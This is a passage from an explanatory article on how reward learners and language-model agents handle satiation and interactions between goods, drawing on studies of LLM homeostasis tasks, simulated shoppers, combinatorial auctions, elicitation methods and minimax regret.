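A budget test can't show whether a chooser accounts for satiation, because any choices that pass the test fit some utility function in which more is never worse (Afriat's theorem).

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this more directly on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one task, the model decides at each step how much to consume to keep a bodily level near a target, while random changes push the level up and down. Each unit consumed earns 1 point. If the level is more than 10 units from the target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of the distance. The prompt includes all previous actions and rewards. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps.

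Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two independent targets, they sometimes controlled both levels for a while and then lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini's requests for the second resource rose from 15 units to 20, then 25, and reached 325 by step 99, when the level was 10,984 above its target. Under the scoring rule, those 325 units added 325 points, while the excess subtracted about 110,000.

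In another task, which had no target, the models could harvest only 10 units per step, split between two resources with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested only the first resource from step 11 onward, finishing with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. Under the task's logarithmic formula, it earned about 25% less from harvesting than it would have with equal totals. A separate penalty for imbalance made the result much worse, subtracting 460 points on the last step, when the harvest earned about 1. Recommending balance in the prompt helped, but some runs still failed.

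The researchers suggest that training on weighted sums of rewards may have taught models to favour extremes, and that models copy their own earlier actions. Copying seems a better explanation for the run in which consumption rose by five units at a time, because a model trying to consume as much as possible could have asked for thousands at once. The experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations, and the study includes examples of failures but no failure rates. Both models are far weaker than those behind current assistants. The researchers plan a version with complementary goods, like left and right shoes, but have not reported results.

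Agents can also stop too soon. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), agents had to submit a set number of valid items, up to 100. A standard agent using GPT-4.1-mini reached its target in only 8% of runs, and 92% of its submissions were duplicates. Giving it a general-purpose memory cut duplicates to 47%, but it then stopped early in 58% of runs. A version designed to enforce the target succeeded in 72% of runs and submitted no duplicates. A grocery-ordering assistant may be more reliable if ordinary software, rather than the model, counts what is already in the basket.

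### Predicting what a person would buy

People are often inconsistent themselves. *GARP-EFM* (2026) uses an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget 50 times, and only 20 of them satisfied GARP throughout. A model that predicted the others perfectly would have to reproduce their contradictions, so it would also violate GARP. Even so, Andrews cites work by Aguiar and Kashaev in which training a forecasting model on artificial, consistent choices substantially improved its predictions of consumers' choices.

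An assistant might instead turn a person's description of what they like into dollar values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether such values agree across questions. Suppose a model estimates that someone values a tent at $120 and a stove at $45. If the tent costs $100 and the stove $40, the person gains $20 from the tent or $5 from the stove, so the model should also rate the tent as the better offer by $15. In the study, the models' answers didn't fit any single set of dollar values.

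Inconsistencies like these make interactions hard to measure. If the model values the tent and stove together at $180, Γ appears to be +$15, but a $15 error in any of the three valuations could have produced it.

#### Simulated shoppers

Companies and researchers also use language models as stand-ins for customers, so the models' predictions can be compared with real behaviour. In a 2025 experiment described in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026), Gui and Toubia asked people and GPT-4o-mini whether they would buy various products at various prices, querying the model 50 times for each product and price. As prices rose, fewer people said they would buy, but the model's "yes" answers first became more common and then less common. The model may have treated a very low, unexplained price as a sign of poor quality, as a shopper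 might.

*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) had a language model shop for nappies. The model generally chose Pampers less often as its price rose, apart from small increases at prices of 35 and 40. That is a plausible pattern of switching between brands, but the study uses the model's own choices as its "ground truth", rather than those of real parents.

In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), simulated buyers with different levels of price-consciousness differed in how strongly they responded to prices, even when the prompts left out definitions of those levels and any comment on whether a price was high.

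*MALLES* (2026) comes closer to what a shopping assistant needs, because it predicts both which product a customer will choose and how many they will order. Its developers trained a language model on real transactions and compared its predictions with 1,000 records of customers' purchases. The model did consistently better than four other simulators based on language models.

Averages are easier to predict than individual choices. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a study of 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's predictions of the average effects correlated with the real ones at about 0.85 to 0.94. But if half of households want only oat milk and half want only cow's milk, a simulator can predict total sales of both perfectly and still choose the wrong milk for every household.

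Most of these tests change a product's price and measure purchases of that product or a rival brand. To find out whether a simulated shopper recognises complements, researchers could give it the price test used in SHOPPER for taco shells and seasoning. They would need to compare its answers with real purchases, since a plausible answer could still be wrong about the size of the effect.

### Bidding for bundles

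Combinatorial auctions are a natural test of whether a language model can learn how someone values goods together, because bidders can offer more or less for a bundle than for its items separately. In *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, Hudson and Sandholm (2002) point out that describing one's preferences fully can require a bid on every bundle, which means more than a million bids for 20 items. They showed that an auctioneer who asks only for the values needed can run the auction with a tiny fraction of this information, and that the fraction shrinks as the number of items grows.

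Even so, bidders may face more questions than they are willing to answer. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) had language models question bidders in ordinary language and represent them in the auction. The models worked alongside an algorithm that learns preferences as a list of alternatives, such as "the tent and the stove, or the cabin". Their best design divided the goods so that their total value to the bidders was close to the highest possible, with a fifth of the queries a traditional method needed.

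A bidder can tell the proxy in one sentence that the stove alone is worth nothing to them ("I only need the stove if I get the tent"). Otherwise, the proxy might learn this only by asking about several bundles. But the results come from a test environment the researchers built, so they don't show how well the proxies would work with real bidders who leave things out or change their minds.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to university courses, where two classes at the same hour are substitutes and a lecture and its laboratory session may be complements. Its language-model proxy improved the value of students' schedules while requiring less input from them. The researchers note that the existing course-assignment system was carefully tested before adoption, and say any version with a language model would need the same testing.

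## How can a reward learner detect and represent interactions between goods?

A system can ask people to report interactions. Course Match, which the Wharton School and Columbia Business School use to assign students to courses, lets each student give every course a value from 0 to 100 and adjust the value of any pair by up to 200 points in either direction. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which students made an average of 1.08 adjustments out of a possible 300, and the median student made none. Their preferences may have been nearly additive, but they also gave values to only half of the 25 courses, and about 16% would have preferred a different schedule from the one they got. A missing adjustment is therefore weak evidence that Γ is zero.

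### Asking about all four combinations

A ranking of the four bundles doesn't determine Γ, so respondents have to say how much each bundle is worth to them. Suppose a camper gives the values used earlier for a tent ($120), a stove ($45) and both ($180). Having neither is worth $0, so Γ is $180 − $120 − $45 = $15.

If each answer is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $15, the standard error of Γ is 15·√3, or about $26, because Γ combines three answers. Averaging 12 independent answers for each bundle, 36 in total, would reduce the standard error to $7.50, half the size of Γ.

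Asking what the stove is worth with and without the tent takes fewer questions. The camper should say $60 with the tent and $45 without it, and the difference is Γ. If these answers are equally noisy, eight of each, or 16 in total, give the same precision. Someone who hears the same question eight times will remember their earlier answers, so a developer would need to vary the questions, for instance by asking whether the camper would pay particular prices. Pooling answers from many campers gives only their average Γ, which can be zero when half of them treat the goods as complements and half as substitutes.

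Lotteries can measure utility where prices would be odd, as with the qualities of a chatbot's answer. Suppose a user likes an answer best when it has both a claim and a supporting source, and least when it has neither. Those utilities can be set to 1 and 0. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, use the standard method for placing other outcomes on this scale. They look for the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting the outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is then p. If p is 0.3 for the claim alone and 0.1 for the source alone, Γ is 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. People find it hard to name an exact probability, so Braziunas and Boutilier ask yes-or-no questions about particular values of p.

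### Varying quantities

Testing only whether a good is present or absent can give the wrong sign for the interaction at other quantities. Suppose a coffee is worth 4 without sugar, 6 with one spoonful and 1 with four, and sugar alone is worth nothing. The interaction Γ is then +2 for one spoonful and −3 for four. A learner that compared only zero and four spoonfuls would conclude that coffee and sugar are substitutes.

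The quantities of the goods also need to vary separately. If everyone in the data has equal amounts x and y of the two goods, then xy is the same as x², and the learner can't distinguish an interaction between the goods from diminishing returns in one of them.

### Testing an additive model where it has no data

A randomly chosen test set has the same mix of situations as the training data, so it can hide an additive model's errors. A better test is to remove every bundle that contains both goods from the training data, then have the model predict the value of those bundles. An additive model trained on A alone, B alone and the bundle with neither must predict u(A) + u(B) − u(neither) for the pair, so it will be wrong by exactly Γ. In the café, it predicts 4 for coffee with sugar, which is worth 6, and 7 for coffee with tea, which is worth 5.

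With 20 features, a developer has 190 pairs to check for interactions. If none of them interact and the developer uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, nine or ten will still appear to on average, so each apparent interaction needs a second test on new data.

Developers can also test a neural reward model by writing four versions of a response, with and without each of two qualities, and calculating Γ from the scores. They would then have to compare the model's Γ with people's answers to the same four versions.

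### What each representation can express

If a developer knows or suspects that goods interact, the model needs a way to represent the interaction. The table shows how many free values each option needs for 20 features that are either present or absent, not counting the constant.

| Representation | What it adds to a weighted sum | Free values |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per feature | Nothing | 20 |
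| A curve for each feature | Diminishing returns and satiation | 20 (80 if each feature has five levels) |
| Five separate groups of four features | Any interaction within a group | 75 |
| A term for every pair | Complements and substitutes, two at a time | 210 |
| A submodular function based on similarity | Substitutes and diminishing returns | 400 |
| A neural network with one layer of 100 units | In principle a wide range of interactions | 2,200 |
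| A value for every combination | Everything | About 1 million (2²⁰) |

When quantities vary, the simplest improvement is to give each feature a curve. A capped curve, which rises up to some quantity and then stays flat, needs only a slope and a cap for each feature. It can represent an extra coffee that adds no value, but if the extra coffee does harm, the curve has to turn down. Developers can also use similar curves to transform reward scores. However, a curve on a single feature can't represent how coffee changes the value of tea.

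Pairwise terms can't represent the value of three goods that are useful only together. Suppose a stove, a gas canister and a lighter are worth 10 as a set, but any one or two are worth nothing. A pairwise model trained on single items and pairs would predict that the set is worth nothing. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* avoids this limit by describing interactions in words. Its prompt template can list three courses as complements and state whether taking them together helps moderately or significantly.

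#### Overlapping groups

Generalised additive models put features that interact into groups and add up the groups' scores. The groups can overlap. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) gives the classic example of wine and the main course, where the wine someone prefers may depend on the dish. A model of dinner might have one group for the main course and wine and another for the wine and dessert:

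u = u₁(main, wine) + u₂(wine, dessert).

This model assumes that once the wine is fixed, the main course doesn't affect the value of a dessert. Peter Fishburn proved that the model is correct if and only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to every combination within each group.

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) models a car rental with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible configurations. The model uses 13 groups of at most five attributes each, so it needs only 378 values rather than one for each configuration.

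Overlap makes the groups' scores hard to interpret. Suppose u₁ is 10 for fish with white wine and 5 for fish with red. If we subtract 5 from u₁ for white wine, add 5 for red, and do the opposite in u₂, the total for every dinner stays the same. But u₁ is now higher for fish with red wine, so a question about u₁ alone has no definite answer. Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by holding fixed the attributes that share a group with the ones in question. A person would compare fish with white wine and fish with red assuming that dessert is, say, ice cream.

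People can compare only about five or six attributes at a time, so questions about small groups are much easier than questions about whole cars. The method still needs questions about whole cars to put the groups on a common scale, but only two per group. Braziunas and Boutilier tested their methods on simulated users and assumed the groups were already known. Finding the groups requires the kinds of tests described above.

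#### Submodular functions

A general submodular function still needs about a million values, because the assumption limits what those values can be without reducing their number. Practical versions calculate the function from something smaller. *Deep Submodular Peripteral Networks* (2024) describes a common choice called facility location:

f(A) = Σᵢ (the largest similarity between item i and any item in A).

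If coffee meets someone's need for caffeine to degree 4 and tea meets it to degree 3, having both meets it to degree 4, so the tea adds nothing. The paper's own method learns a submodular function from comparisons in which people say which option they prefer and by how much.

These functions can't represent complements directly. *Fair Allocation with Dichotomous Preferences over Item Complements* (2026) handles them by merging each set of complements into one item. A left and a right shoe become a pair, and a second pair can then add less value than the first. The method works only if the designer knows which items to merge.

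#### Neural networks over whole bundles

Soumalias and colleagues train a separate neural network for each student, starting from the values the student entered in Course Match. The system then repeatedly asks which of two schedules the student prefers and updates the network. In simulations, ten questions raised students' average utility by 7% to 11%, and that of the worst-off student by 17% to 29%. The method also helped simulated students with additive preferences, so some of the gain came from correcting mistakes in the values they had entered rather than from learning interactions. The networks assume that an extra course never lowers the value of a schedule, so they cannot represent goods that become harmful in excess, such as a fifth coffee.

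People find comparisons like these easier than naming values. Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, note that consumers find it notoriously hard to value bundles reliably, and give algorithms that learn submodular and other functions from comparisons alone. The learned function predicts which of two bundles someone prefers, which is often enough to choose a bundle but doesn't determine Γ.

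### Treating interactions as extra goods

*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* models a consumer who learns her own tastes by trying bundles and fitting a least-squares regression to how much she enjoyed them. She treats each pair of goods as an extra good, so m goods give m + m(m − 1)/2 terms, or 210 for 20 goods.

Her estimates converge to the truth if and only if her experiences keep adding information about every weighted combination of the terms. If she always has coffee and tea together, for example, she never learns the difference between their values. The researchers had the same problem when they applied their additive model to films, treating each film as a bundle of actors. They had to drop Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint, who had appeared in exactly the same films in the data.

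When goods don't interact, a reward learner learns fastest by trying each good alone, equally often. To learn about interactions, she also has to try pairs. Suppose she knows the value of having nothing and has time for 210 experiences with 20 goods. If she assumes additivity and tries only single goods, she can try each one about ten times, and the standard error of each value is about 0.31 times the noise in one experience. If she tries every good and every pair once, the standard error is equal to the noise for each good and about 1.7 times the noise for each interaction. When she has tried only single goods and pairs, errors in her estimate of the interaction between coffee and sugar are uncorrelated with errors in her estimate of the value of an egg.

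The convergence result also assumes that tastes stay constant, which leaves out people who tire of a song. It further assumes that the consumer knows her baseline, the utility of having nothing. A wrong baseline causes a bias that more experience doesn't remove. Suppose having neither good is worth 1 and each good adds 2 regardless of the other, so one good is worth 3 and both are worth 5. A consumer who assumes that having neither is worth 0 will calculate Γ as 5 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −1 and mistake independent goods for substitutes. A survey should therefore ask about having neither good, even when the answer seems obvious.

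### Asking people why

When people explain their choices, a reward learner can find out which features matter from fewer comparisons. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people to choose between pairs of mushrooms that differed in features such as colour, shape and smell. Some people also said which mushroom was better on each feature and described which features had affected their choice. The learner treated any feature they left out as irrelevant, and created extra training examples by swapping the two mushrooms' values for that feature.

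With 36 participants, this led to more accurate rewards from the same number of comparisons. People who answered the feature-by-feature questions alone took longer and were more frustrated than people who only compared mushrooms. People who also described the important features were not significantly slower or more frustrated, but each group had only 12 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers gave participants the reward function to use, so the study doesn't show how well people can explain their own tastes.

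The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so swapping can produce a false training example when features interact. The driver in the earlier example rates a fast car with a wide gap at 2 and a slow car with a narrow gap at −1. Suppose they choose the fast car and explain that it is faster. The learner assumes that the gap didn't matter, swaps the gaps, and adds a training example in which a fast car with a narrow gap (which the driver rates at −10) beats a slow car with a wide gap (which they rate at 0). The learner could avoid this mistake by asking whether the driver would still prefer the faster car if its gap were narrow.

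### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also leave the model as it is and change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a delivery game like the one in Knox's earlier study of summed reward and regret. To move people's choices between clips towards either model, they displayed each clip's total reward or regret, trained people to calculate it, or reworded the question. For example, they encouraged summed reward by asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"

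| Intervention | People per group | Moved choices towards summed reward? | Moved choices towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. People trained on regret reported more trouble focusing than those trained on summed reward.

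Closer agreement between people's choices and a preference model usually led to better learned rewards, but data from people trained to use summed reward in the same game led to worse ones. Rewording a question also had an unintended effect in a version of the game with random outcomes. The question was meant to encourage a third model, but it had no significant effect in that direction and moved choices towards the regret model instead.

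Training may, however, change the preference people report. Suppose a café trains its customers to value each drink separately and add up the values. They would report 7 for coffee with tea, although having both is worth only 5 to them. An additive model would fit these answers perfectly, and a test on unseen pairs would also give a Γ of zero. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change only how people express their preferences, and they could check the learned rewards because they had taught everyone the true reward. Developers don't know people's real values, so they can't make the same check. The experiments also used rewards that add up over time, so they don't show what happens when people with interacting preferences learn to answer additively.

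### When an additive model is the better choice

In the earlier example with one interaction, an additive model predicted better when data were scarce, despite being wrong. With more features, that advantage can last longer. Suppose the noise in people's ratings again has a standard deviation of 2, and each of 20 features is present half the time. Ten of the 190 pairs interact, each with a Γ of 1 or −1. Omitting the interactions adds about 0.63 to the average squared error. Estimating all 190 from n ratings adds roughly 760/n, so the full pairwise model predicts worse than the additive one until there are about 1,200 ratings. A model with terms for only the ten real interactions would predict better than the additive one after about 64. Detecting which pairs interact is therefore useful even to a developer who wants a simple model.

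Additive models are also a good choice when interactions are too weak to affect decisions, or when the system will stay close to the situations in its data. For example, a model of a driver who always keeps a wide gap needs no term for the interaction between speed and closeness, as long as the system using it always keeps a wide gap too.

### Choosing cautiously when the shape is uncertain

Reward functions with different shapes often fit the data equally well but predict different values beyond it. Suppose someone's first two cups of tea are worth 3 and 1, and a system can pour up to five. Each further cup might be worth 2 less than the one before, or each might be worth 1.

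| Cups | Total if value keeps falling | Total if value levels off at 1 | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | −5 | 7 | 9 |

The last column compares each choice with the best one for each shape, which is two cups if the value keeps falling and five if it levels off. A system that assumed the more favourable shape would pour five cups and could lose 9. Under minimax regret, the rule Braziunas and Boutilier use, it would pour three cups, because that choice has the smallest worst-case loss.

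The same calculation shows which question to ask next. Both shapes give the same values for the first two cups, so more data on those won't distinguish them, but the value of a third cup would. In the car-rental simulations, choosing questions this way cut the largest possible loss by about five sixths in fewer than 40 questions.

The guarantee covers only the shapes the developer has listed. If a third cup would keep this person awake all night, the loss from pouring it could be far greater than 2. A developer who suspects the list is incomplete could have the system pour one cup at a time and ask before pouring another.
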